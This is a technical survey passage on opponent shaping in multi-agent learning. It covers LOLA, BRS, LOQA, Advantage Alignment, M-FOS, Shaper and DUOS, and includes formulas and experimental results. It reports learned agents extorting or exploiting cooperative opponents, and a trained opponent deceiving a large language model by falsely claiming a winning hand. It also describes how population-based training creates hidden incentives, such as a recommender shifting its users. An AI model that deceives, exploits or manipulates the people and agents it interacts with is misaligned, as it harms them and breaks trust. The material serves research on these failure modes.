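Multi-step Hessian bias appears only when K is greater than 1. The opponent's second step starts from wherever the first one ended, so the chain rule brings in H, the Hessian of the opponent's reward in its own parameters. Each extra step multiplies the derivative by I + αH, where I is the identity matrix. Automatic differentiation of sampled rewards gets H wrong, because it treats the sampled games as fixed and ignores the fact that a different policy would have produced different games. If Δ_H is the largest bias in the estimated Hessian, Δ_J the largest bias in the estimated mixed derivative and e the average error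 in the opponent's final parameters, the total bias is at most of order

(1 + αc + Δ_H)^(K−1) · (e + Δ_J + K − 1).

With αc = 0.1, a Δ_H of 0.2 raises the first factor from 1.5 to 2.9 over five steps. For more than one step, the bound stays above zero even if every estimate is perfect, so it shows how bias can grow but not how large it is. In small problems where Liu and colleagues could compute the exact meta-gradient, estimates from plain automatic differentiation correlated weakly with it after five inner steps, while those from an estimator with a better Hessian still correlated fairly well.

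LOLA normally looks one step ahead, so it avoids the Hessian. However, plain automatic differentiation would compute a response term of zero, as if the programmer had applied a stop-gradient to the opponent's step. This is because the opponent's sampled gradient contains its own log-probabilities and recorded rewards, and neither depends on the agent's parameters, θ₁. A technique called DiCE prevents this by multiplying each reward by a factor that equals 1 but has the same derivative as the log-probability of all the actions so far, by both agents.

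In Liu and colleagues' experiments with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, this version of LOLA failed when it used the default 128 games to estimate the opponent's step, but succeeded with 1,024. By the bound above, that increase cuts the compositional error by a factor of about 2.8. Using the exact step, or reusing games from earlier policies with suitable weights, also helped. The results also depended on the estimate of the agent's own gradient.

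### A dispute about the right target

Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* that much of this effort to estimate the Hessian is misdirected. Liu and colleagues define bias relative to a learner that takes the average gradient step, but a real learner computes its step from the particular games it has played. Given those games, the step is an ordinary function of the parameters, and plain backpropagation differentiates it correctly. The Hessian of the average objective contains an extra term, the log-probability's gradient times its own transpose, weighted by reward. Including an estimate of that term adds bias except in special cases where the term vanishes, such as problems without rewards.

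Plain backpropagation leaves out the effect of earlier parameters on which games the learner sees. Vuorio and colleagues account for this with a separate sampling correction. They tested the estimators on a problem where an outer loop tunes two learning rates for an agent choosing between options with unknown rewards. The estimator with the correction settled at the same local optimum as a slow but unbiased method, while DiCE and the estimator without the correction moved away from it.

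The correction is noisy, and its variance grows with the number of games in the inner loop, so the larger batches that reduce compositional bias make the noise worse. The unbiased estimator's variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the simplest biased one. In a gridworld, the correction made learning very slow when the gradient passed through many steps. Liu and colleagues accept that the sampled target is the right one for some problems, but prefer the average step for its lower variance. They consider the right target for LOLA an open question.

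For one small step by the opponent, the two sides nearly agree. If D is the set of games from which the opponent learns and ĝ(D) its estimated gradient, the response term for a sampled step is the average of

∂ log p(D)/∂θ₁ · V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + ηĝ(D)).

Replacing V₁ with a linear function of η gives exactly LOLA's response term. The dispute therefore matters for LOLA mainly when the opponent takes large steps or many of them. The expression contains no derivative of the opponent's learning rule, so an agent could estimate it by letting the opponent learn and recording the reward that follows. This is close to what Model-Free Opponent Shaping does.

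### When both sides anticipate each other

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent learns naively. When two LOLA agents meet, this assumption is wrong for both, so each makes a different update from the one the other predicted. POLA has the same inconsistency. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to methods that account for other agents' learning in general, since they often assume that the other agents aren't doing the same.

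Foerster and colleagues tried giving the agent a better assumption about its opponent. Their second-order LOLA agent expects the opponent to use ordinary LOLA. It averaged −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, which averaged −1.14, so both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other. This suggests there is little to gain from outguessing LOLA in this game, at least with gradients. The better assumption also doesn't remove the inconsistency, because a second-order agent is wrong about another second-order agent, and the same problem recurs at every higher order.

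Meulemans and colleagues instead start from embedded Bayesian agents, which consider hypotheses about whole universes. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for everything the agent will observe and for the agent's own actions. The agent updates these hypotheses by Bayes' rule from its observations and its own actions, and plans using the resulting predictions. Other agents' learning is part of how a universe unfolds, so the agent doesn't need a separate assumption about it.

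An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Suppose it plays one round of the dilemma and believes the other player will match its choice with probability m. Its expected reward is −3 + 2m for cooperating and −2m for defecting, so it cooperates if m is above 3/4. Equivalently, the other player's probability of cooperating must be more than 1/2 higher if the agent cooperates than if it defects, which is the same threshold as in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb game. Meulemans and colleagues link this reasoning to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Under the rival causal decision theory, the agent should defect even against an exact copy of itself, because it can't influence a simultaneous choice.

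The first part of the theory assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the agent gives some positive probability to the universe it is actually in. A classic theorem then guarantees that its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the other agents never stop learning. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent best responds to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Under further conditions, they approach an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities.

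The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. If agent 1's best policy isn't among agent 2's hypotheses, adding it changes agent 2's beliefs and hence its best policy, which may then be missing from agent 1's hypotheses. The set of hypotheses has to contain the policies that are optimal for agents who use that set. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists. They call it the Reflective Universal Inductor, and it can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use it. Its hypotheses include every computable universe, with more weight on simpler ones. No ordinary program can compute predictions that cover all of these, so the proof shows that the recursion has a consistent solution but doesn't provide a way to train an agent.

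Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the slope is correct, because the theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. An agent that always defects can predict the others perfectly and still be wrong about what they would do if it began to cooperate.

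## Training against a learned opponent that reads the policy

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans et al., 2024) showed that an opponent that keeps optimising can exploit POLA agents, which look only a few learning steps ahead. Its method, BRS, skips the opponent's learning steps and trains a network, called the detective, that takes the agent's policy as input and approximates the best response to it. The agent then improves by backpropagating through the detective. BRS comes closer than any other published method to fitting a model of a predictor and differentiating through it.

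### How the detective reads a policy

BRS treats the game as a bilevel problem. In the inner problem, the detective maximises its own return against a given agent. In the outer problem, the agent maximises its return against the detective's response. Solving the inner problem separately for every agent would take too long, so BRS trains one detective to respond to many agents.

The detective does not receive the agent's parameters as input. Before each move, it simulates short continuations of the game for every action it could take. In each continuation, the detective takes that action and then moves at random, while the agent follows its policy. The detective's average return becomes an input to its network, alongside the history of the game. In the Coin Game, it used 16 continuations of four steps.

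Two sets of parameters that produce the same behaviour therefore draw the same response, apart from sampling noise. This is not true of LOLA. But the simulations miss any behaviour that takes more than four steps to appear, so an agent that retaliates only after a long run of thefts would look lenient. The sampling noise also flattens the detective's learned reaction to the simulated returns, as regression dilution did in the Newcomb game.

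To train the detective, the program draws one of the last 512 versions of the agent, adds normal noise with variance 0.01 to its parameters, and updates the detective to earn more against it. The detective could fit any slope without the variation between policies that the old versions and the noise provide. The agent then plays the current detective and updates its own policy. It also plays against itself, and the ablations show why.

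### The two-term gradient

Let R be the agent's return, π its policy and D(b | π, s) the probability that the detective takes action b in state s. The agent's gradient is the average of

R · Σ_t [∇ log π(a_t | s_t) + ∇ log D(b_t | π, s_t)],

where both derivatives are with respect to the agent's parameters. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, the detective-backpropagation term, is the response term. It changes the agent's behaviour in the simulated continuations so that the detective more often takes actions that go with high returns for the agent. DiCE carries the derivative through the sampled moves in those continuations.

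Another way to credit the agent for its simulated behaviour is to make the simulations part of the game. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, study followers that learn about a leader only by querying its policy. They prove that if the leader's episode includes these queries, the leader faces a standard reinforcement learning problem with hidden information. Its answers to the queries then count as actions, and an ordinary policy gradient credits them. They also prove that reinforcement learning can fail for a leader whose followers respond immediately, without visibly adapting first.

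The agent's returns come from games against the detective, so level error trains the agent against the wrong opponent. Slope error enters through the second term. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023), an earlier method with a similar design, has some protection from slope error. It searches for equilibria by minimising exploitability, the total that players could gain by each changing strategy alone. It also differentiates through a learned best-response function, which takes the players' strategies or network parameters as input. This response maximises the same quantity that the outer loop minimises. At an exact best response in the interior of the strategy space, small changes in the response leave that quantity unchanged to first order, so the response term is zero whatever the slope. A BRS agent and its detective have different objectives, so the agent lacks this protection.

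The Coin Game code also departs from the total derivative. It gives each term its own Adam optimiser, which rescales a gradient by its recent size. This rescaling would largely correct the detective's slope if it were too small by a constant factor, but it also removes the relative size of the two terms. In the Newcomb game, noise-free derivatives of −5 and +10 would become steps of equal size and opposite sign, and cancel.

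### Why an exact best response gives no useful gradient

A best response often jumps as the policy changes. Suppose two players play two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs. The agent cooperates in the first round. In the second, it cooperates with probability r if the opponent cooperated in the first round, and otherwise defects. The opponent gains nothing by cooperating in the last round. Cooperating in the first round lowers its payoff in that round by 1 and raises its expected payoff in the second by 2r, so a best responder cooperates in the first round only if r exceeds 1/2.

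The agent therefore earns −5 when r is below 1/2 and −3 − r when it is above. The derivative is 0 below 1/2 and −1 above it. An agent at r = 0.3 would stay there because its gradient is zero, even though moving just past 1/2 would raise its payoff by 1.5. To give a useful gradient, the detective has to smooth out the jump, which means getting some responses wrong.

In the BRS experiments on the six-step iterated prisoner's dilemma, the detective is a tree search instead of a learned network. At each step, it samples the agent's action and branches on both of its own actions, then picks the path that gives it the highest return. The agent receives its own return from that path. The gradient includes the log-probabilities of all the agent's sampled actions, including those on rejected paths, because the search may have rejected a path due to the agent's threat of retaliation.

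This search smooths the response by choosing after the agent's replies are sampled. In the two-round game, it cooperates whenever the agent's sampled reply to cooperation is to cooperate, which has probability r. The agent then earns −5 + r on average, so the derivative with respect to r is +1 everywhere and leads to full reciprocity. In the six-step experiment, agents trained with the tree search and self-play learned tit-for-tat on average over 10 seeds.

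### The Coin Game and an independent responder

The Coin Game needs a learned detective because cooperating or defecting in it takes a sequence of moves. Each game lasted 50 steps on a 3 × 3 grid. Each pair of trained agents played 32 games, and the table gives the average rewards per step.

| Agent | Against itself | Against a constant defector | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.34 | −0.31 | none (fixed rule) |
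| BRS | 0.33 | −0.11 | 3 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 | 6 |

BRS agents cooperated almost fully with themselves but lost more to the constant defector. The POLA average covers six seeds, of which two produced agents that exploited others and could not cooperate with themselves, and four produced agents that cooperated but could be exploited.

The agent might have found a policy that the detective cooperates with only because it misjudges that policy, so high returns against the detective would not show that BRS works. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore tested the agents against Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses each move by simulating many continuations against the agent's actual policy. The search shares no weights with the detective, so it should not make the same errors. It always cooperated with BRS agents. Against POLA agents, it earned more by defecting some of the time than it would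 have by always cooperating.

This is good evidence that the BRS agents' success did not depend on errors specific to the detective. But tree search is also approximate, so a stronger responder might find a profitable defection that it missed. Three seeds are too few to show how often training fails.

Games between BRS and POLA agents suggest why POLA agents were exploitable. When a BRS agent had cooperated and a POLA agent defected, the BRS agent retaliated 798 times out of 950. When the roles were reversed, the POLA agent retaliated 22 times out of 72. POLA's better score against the constant defector may therefore reflect a general readiness to defect more than retaliation.

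### What the ablations reveal

Training the detective without old agents or added noise made the results more variable but hardly changed their average. A single agent may still have given the detective enough variation to learn from, because its simulated returns differ from state to state. Aghajohari and colleagues warn that more complex games may need more diverse agents than their buffer provides.

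Without self-play, the agents instead learned to defect first in the prisoner's dilemma and then copy the opponent's last move. Against a best responder in the six-step game, this policy earns −7, compared with −8 for tit-for-tat, while the responder's return falls from −5 to −7. The responder still cooperates for five rounds, because always defecting would earn it −12. But two agents with this policy defect in every round and earn −12 each, whereas two tit-for-tat agents earn −6 each.

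With exact returns instead of samples, the agents without self-play learned extortion, defecting as often as they could while keeping cooperation the opponent's best response. Extortion is also optimal in the two-round game. Just above r = 1/2, the agent earns almost −3.5 and the opponent about −2, which is no better than the opponent could get by defecting. At r = 1, the agent would earn −4 and the opponent −1.

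The Coin Game agents without self-play also earned high returns against tree search, which earned much less against them than against ordinary BRS agents. They exploited opponents that always cooperated and did not cooperate with themselves. If a responder accepts any terms better than its alternative, the best policy offers only slightly better ones, and a more accurate model lets the agent get closer to the limit. Extortion therefore isn't a sign that the detective was wrong. Being close to the limit also makes the policy fragile. If an opponent in the two-round game held out for r = 0.55, an agent at 0.51 would earn −5 instead of −3.51.

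Self-play counters this by changing the objective. In a symmetric game, the self-play gradient is proportional to the gradient of the two agents' combined reward, and in a zero-sum game it is zero. Much of the 0.33 that BRS agents earn against themselves therefore comes from this extra objective rather than from differentiating through the detective.

### LOQA

Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (LOQA; Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) replaces the detective with a formula. It assumes that the opponent takes action b in state s with probability proportional to exp Q(s, b), where Q is the opponent's expected return from that action. Q depends on what the agent does next, so if the agent begins to punish defection, the opponent's Q for defection falls, and the formula gives the resulting change in the opponent's behaviour.

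The learned part is a network that estimates Q. The agent can use the opponent's own network or fit one from the opponent's rewards. For the action the opponent took, LOQA estimates how Q depends on the agent's policy from the opponent's later rewards and the log-probabilities of the agent's later actions, rather than by differentiating the network. For the other actions, it treats the network's outputs as constants. Errors in the values of those outputs therefore affect the response term only by changing its weight.

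The formula poses the larger risk of slope error. Suppose the opponent has two actions and is really five times as sensitive to their values as LOQA assumes. When the actions are equally good, the true slope of its choice probability is 1.25 and the assumed slope is 0.25, so the response term is five times too small. When one action is better by 1, the true slope is about 0.03 and the assumed slope is about 0.20, so the term is about six times too large. More data would not help, because LOQA does not fit the sensitivity.

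In the Coin Game, over 10 seeds, LOQA agents averaged 0.30 against themselves (full cooperation gave 0.35) and −0.05 against an agent that always defects. Training took two hours on one GPU, compared with eight for POLA. BRS runs took 48 hours on half a GPU. On larger grids, all three LOQA runs at each size up to 6 × 6 met a demanding standard for cooperation and retaliation, while no POLA run met it above 3 × 3. The evaluation did not include a best responder such as tree search, so it doesn't show whether LOQA agents share the weakness found in POLA.

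### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) simplifies LOQA's response term so that it needs no explicit model of the opponent's policy. An advantage is the expected return after the players' current actions minus the average expected return from that state. Let A_t be the agent's advantage at step t and B_t the opponent's. The method again assumes that the opponent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, but the value is now first multiplied by a sensitivity β.

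If an opponent's action at step k was good for the agent, A_k is positive and the agent should make that action more valuable to the opponent. It can do so through its own later actions, weighted by B_t as in a policy gradient for the opponent's reward. Collecting the terms for each step t gives an ordinary policy gradient with A_t replaced by

A_t + βγ · (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A_k) · B_t,

where γ is the discount factor. If the game has gone better than expected for the agent, the added term favours actions that help the opponent. If it has gone worse, the term favours actions that hurt the opponent.

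The agent learns to estimate both players' advantages, but the opponent's responsiveness is an assumption, set by β. A wrong β therefore makes the whole response term too large or too small. Duque and colleagues also replaced the discount weights with 1/(1 + t) in their implementation because it worked better, so the computed term differs from the one they derived.

If the advantage B_t is too high by an amount that depends only on the current state, the error averages out, as with any baseline in a policy gradient. A similar error in the advantage A_k does not average out, because it multiplies the effect of the agent's later actions on the opponent. An agent that overestimates its past advantages will therefore help the opponent even when the opponent has done nothing to earn it.

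Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, argue that this error partly explains the method's success. The network that estimates an agent's value lags behind the agent's improving policy, so the agent's advantages are positive on average early in training. If b is the average of the discounted sum in the formula, the agent gives the other players' advantages an extra weight of βγb. At a weight of 1, this part of the update is the same as training on everyone's combined reward. Reaching that weight with the β of 0.2 and γ of 0.9 used in their experiments would require a b of about 5.6. The bias disappears once the value estimates catch up.

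This early push may matter because the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Duque and colleagues present this as a guarantee of stability, but it also means that the term doesn't push two agents that always defect towards cooperation.

The 2026 paper applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, after making spending on mitigation 70 times as effective so that the simulation became a social dilemma. The agents produced more total wealth than those trained by ordinary PPO, while spending less on mitigation. Only Advantage Alignment used self-play in this comparison, because self-play made PPO worse. In an earlier test with seven agents harvesting apples that could run out, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, while the best baseline scored 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the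 best of 10 seeds, so it partly reflects selection among trained policies.

### Language models and a newly trained opponent

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment to fine-tune the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Instead of using a value network, they took the average return of other games with the same random events and subtracted it from each game's return. The resulting advantages average exactly zero across a group, so the overall bias from a lagging value network cannot arise. Six of the eight seeds still learned to cooperate, while all three seeds trained with β = 0 became greedy, so the lag is not necessary for cooperation.

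A different error remains because the average includes games with different histories. An agent's advantages therefore tend to look positive throughout a game that is going well and negative throughout one that is going badly. By the formula above, this strengthens the tendency to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

In a game where players divide items that they value differently, the trained agents earned about 110 per round against copies of themselves, compared with 82.5 for greedy agents. Against players that always cooperated, they earned 134 while the cooperators earned 103, so they also exploited compliance. All three runs on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down with the same settings. Training requires the other players' advantages, but running the finished agent does not.

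Piche and colleagues then ran a test like the tree search in BRS. They froze each trained agent and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new opponent against it, in a game where the players exchange messages before dividing coins. Over eight seeds, the new opponents learned to cooperate. The same procedure found a way to exploit a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. The opponent learned to claim falsely that its rock-paper-scissors hand had won, which would entitle it to more coins, and the larger model accepted the claim. Because the procedure can find exploits that are easy enough to learn, its failure to find one against the Advantage Alignment agents is more informative.

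## Outer loops that select among whole policies

Most of the methods so far compute a derivative that includes the predictor's response. Policy-level selection can reward a policy for the response it causes without computing that derivative, but only if the policy's score depends on that response and the outer loop can keep or reproduce whatever caused it.

### Short-sighted learners in a population

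Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer loop could change a learner's behaviour without any change to its loss or reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by its own outputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to drive them away is hidden if the recommender would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

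Most of the tests used population-based training (PBT) as the outer loop. Several learners train in parallel for an interval of T steps. The program then scores them, overwrites the parameters and settings of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%, and makes small random changes to the settings. In these tests, the only setting was the learning rate, and the score was the learner's performance on the last step of the interval.

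In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But if the second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its squared error, but removes an error of 1 on the first number if that number normally has a variance of 1. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts more error on the second number to reduce its error on the first.

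The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot see. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's reward by 1.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of the Newcomb game divided by ten, minus 1, with the previous action in place of the forecast. The direct term is −1/2 and the response term is +1, so an agent that always cooperates earns 1/2 more per step than one that always defects. The inner learner uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a discount factor of 0, so it should respond only to the direct term. Defecting therefore counts as a pass, because it shows the learner is as short-sighted as its designer intended.

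The learners almost always passed both tests without an outer loop, but often failed with PBT and a large population. Shorter intervals made failure more common because they gave the outer loop more chances to copy. Larger populations also made it more common because they were more likely to contain an unusual learner that did well by cooperating, and PBT could then spread that learner's behavior.

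### Two ways for the response to reach the score

The outer loop's longer horizon could explain some of the failures, since a learner that keeps cooperating over an interval of several steps collects the benefits of its earlier cooperation. But it does not explain why learners also failed when T was 1 and PBT evaluated them on every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation between cooperating now and having cooperated on the previous step. A learner that cooperates now is therefore probably receiving the extra 1, and PBT copies the learners that are doing well.

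In their example, five agents all cooperate until one switches to defection. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so PBT copies it over a second agent. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2 because it defected on the previous step. If we continue the example, both defectors soon earn −1/2, PBT overwrites them with cooperators one at a time, and the whole population cooperates again.

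Two control experiments distinguished between the explanations. In the first, REINFORCE replaced PBT as the outer loop and adjusted the parameters to raise the sum of the last T rewards. Only agents trained with T greater than 1 learned to cooperate, as expected if the longer horizon caused the cooperation.

The second control was a Q-learning agent with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0. It explored on 10% of steps, and in 3 of 5 runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, this happened 10 times. The researchers had given the agent an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after a defection, and had set its first state to cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

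In the cooperative runs, the estimated values of both actions stayed near −0.07. The payoffs give these averages if 7% of cooperative steps and 57% of defections followed a defection. Since the agent must switch to defection about as often as it switches back, those shares imply that it cooperated on 86% of steps, which matches what the researchers observed. Defections came in runs, so most of them took place in the bad state left by an earlier defection, and defecting looked no better than cooperating. Pooled data misled the world model in the Newcomb game in the same way. These agents don't contradict the theorem that value-based agents reach ratifiable policies if they converge, because they kept switching between policies.

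### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which keeps a policy's score from including responses to that policy. N learners rotate through N copies of the environment, moving to the next copy at every step. If N is larger than the interval between outer-loop steps, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra 1 that a cooperator creates then goes to the next learner in that copy. All learners are equally likely to benefit from a predecessor's cooperation, and a defector scores 1/2 more than a cooperator in the same position.

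In both tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and it stopped the Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating. The exception was a population of 10 with an interval of 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time, possibly because frequent copying in a small population makes neighbours alike, so cooperators tend to follow other cooperators and benefit from them.

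The method failed in a simulated news recommender. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, the user becomes more interested in that type of article, and becomes more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them. The outer loop compared 20 recommenders every 10 steps and copied the most accurate. It changed only the networks' weights, not any settings.

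Over 20 trials, population-based training (PBT) made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained with PBT had changed their users more than the others had if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below. The researchers built these changes into the simulation, so the result shows that an outer loop can increase them, but not how large they would be on a real website.

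Context swapping made no clear difference to the shift with PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies diverge, so the best recommendations for one population of users may be wrong for the next.

Swapping has another limit, which their tests do not cover. It works when the environment stores the response, as it stores the previous action in the prisoner's dilemma. But a forecaster that reads the current policy would respond to each learner as it arrived, so a one-boxer would find a full box in every copy. Swapping also assumes that the copies do not affect each other, which would be false if drivers everywhere learned what to expect from one make of car.

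### An environment that reads action probabilities

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study environments that can replace the action an agent chooses, and the replacement may depend on the agent's whole policy. Their inverting bandit has three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment carries out action a with probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), where π(a) is the probability the policy gives that action, so it performs an action less often the more the agent favours it.

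| Method | Probabilities given to the actions worth 1, 0 and −1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Q-learning | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.46 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | −0.54 |

Q-learning correctly learns that the first action is worth most when the environment performs it. It then puts all its probability on that action, and the environment almost always performs a different one. Both standard methods earned less than a uniformly random policy, which would have earned 0. The evolutionary method tries slightly altered policies and moves towards those with higher returns, without modelling how the environment turns probabilities into actions. It came close to the best possible reward, about 0.575 by direct calculation.

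Langlois and Everitt prove the general version of this contrast. A policy that maximises measured return is optimal in the environment that contains the modification, whereas one that satisfies the equations behind Q-learning is optimal in an environment where every action goes through unaltered. Evolutionary search needs a lot of experience, however, and in another of their tasks it took orders of magnitude more data than the other methods.

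### Treating a whole game as one step

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, apply reinforcement learning one level up. Their method, M-FOS, plays a meta-game in which each step is a complete game against a learning opponent. Let x_k and y_k be the two players' policies in game k, and let f be the opponent's learning rule. After each game, a network called the meta-policy chooses the agent's next policy, x_{k+1}, and the opponent updates to

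y_{k+1} = f(x_k, y_k).

Training raises the agent's total reward over 100 games. In the meta-game, each action is a whole policy, and the opponent's learning is a transition that depends on that action. The opponent's learning rule f does not contain the meta-policy's parameters, so f drops out of the policy gradient, but the gradient still accounts for the opponent's response. The agent therefore needs neither f nor its derivative. The earlier difficulty would return only if the opponent could predict the meta-policy itself.

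In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. M-FOS reciprocated until the opponent was cooperative, then alternated between extortion and outright defection, switching before the opponent's gradient steps could adapt. Against LOLA, M-FOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA averaged −2.09.

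The result against LOLA depended on the outer optimiser. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both PPO and a genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates the best meta-policies, and reported the better result for each opponent. The genetic algorithm found the strategy that exploited LOLA, while PPO scored −1.03, about the same as mutual cooperation. PPO did better than the genetic algorithm against the naive learner.

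Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 against each other. Independent learners are unstable in such games, so each agent first trained against naive learners and then played against another M-FOS agent with gradually increasing probability.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) presents Shaper, which replaces M-FOS's two networks with one recurrent network that plays the game directly. The network keeps its memory from one game to the next, so it can observe how the opponent is learning, and clears it only after a series of games. An evolutionary method then updates the network's weights according to its total reward over the series.

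The table gives average rewards against naive learners, with the agent's reward first and the opponent's second. The gridworld is a longer version of the dilemma in which players collect tokens that determine how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. The Good Shepherd is an earlier method that uses evolution to choose one fixed, memoryless policy.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma, per step | Gridworld, per episode |
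|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |

Shaper exploited its opponent almost completely in the simple game, but in the gridworld it made both players much better off. It took most of the defection tokens early on, which left its opponent to learn with cooperative ones. The choice of outer optimiser mattered here too, as M-FOS earned 15.5 when trained with evolution but only 7.4 with PPO.

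High scores in the Coin Game turned out to be weaker evidence of shaping. Khan and colleagues found that a trained agent could collect every coin before a new opponent reached any, so the opponent never learned. The Good Shepherd, which has no memory, also scored well there because the positions of players and coins often reveal who has just defected.

In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived an upper bound on how much experience a simplified M-FOS needs. Their version divides the space of policies into a grid, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the inner game and with the number of agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two policies with five probabilities each, and ten possible values per probability, give the meta-game 10¹⁰ states. The bound applies to an agent that learns about each grid cell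 separately, whereas M-FOS's neural network can generalise between similar policies. But in experiments with a small matching game, the experience required also grew exponentially.

### Learning an update rule

In simple games, M-FOS needs access to the opponent's policy, and its way of learning is implicit in a network. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, which instead trains a rule that updates a separate policy from the agent's own experience. After each match, the rule takes as input how often each situation arose, how the opponent acted in it and what the agent earned. It outputs a change to the log-odds of cooperating in each of the five situations. During training, every lifetime of 100 matches starts from a new random policy, so success has to come from the rule.

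Differentiating the lifetime's reward would mean backpropagating through 100 updates by both players, and the derivative can explode over so many steps, as it can over a long imagined trajectory. Lee and colleagues avoid such explosions by adding random noise to the rule's outputs and reinforcing the noise that led to better lifetimes. If y is the rule's output, ỹ the output with noise, σ the noise's standard deviation (0.3) and η the rule's parameters, each update contributes

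(G − b) · (∂y/∂η)ᵀ(ỹ − y)/σ²

to the gradient. G is a weighted sum of the values of the agent's later policies, and b is the average of the same sum over three other lifetimes that began from the same policies. No derivative passes through either player's learning, so this also avoids the bias that sampled Hessians bring into meta-gradients. In exchange, the estimate is noisy, because a single lifetime contains 500 perturbed outputs.

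In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, DUOS averaged 3.96 against a naive learner, which averaged 0.90. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When these lifetimes were replayed with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onward, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The final policy exploits an opponent that earlier policies had taught to cooperate, and a search for one good fixed policy would not have found this sequence of policies.

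DUOS had the highest average score in a nine-method tournament of the game, with 2.18 per round compared with 1.96 for LOLA with opponent modelling. However, it scored lower than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. Some of that cooperation comes from the training objective, which credited both copies with their average reward in self-play.

The tournament left out two methods from the previous section because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce their published results in the prisoner's dilemma. LOQA succeeded on one of three seeds with its published settings and on none with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, but it had no released code for this game, so the reconstruction may have caused the failures.

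### Shaping by language-model agents

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used the same two-level arrangement with a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, as both players. The opponent updates its weights after each 20-round game, and the shaping agent updates only after every five games. The shaping agent's prompt contains the last round's actions and a running count of past outcomes, which replace Shaper's recurrent memory.

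Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and earned 1.00 each. When one of the two was a shaping agent, it earned 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.10. The results were similar when the opponent began by cooperating about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. In a control experiment, an agent that received a summary of past play but updated after every game did not get these results, so the longer outer loop was necessary.

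Shaping helped both players in Stag Hunt, where hunting a stag gives the highest reward, but only if both players choose it. Ordinary learners usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30, while a shaping agent and its opponent earned 3.96 each. The agents could only choose between two single-token actions, so the experiments give little evidence about agents that can negotiate or make threats in words.

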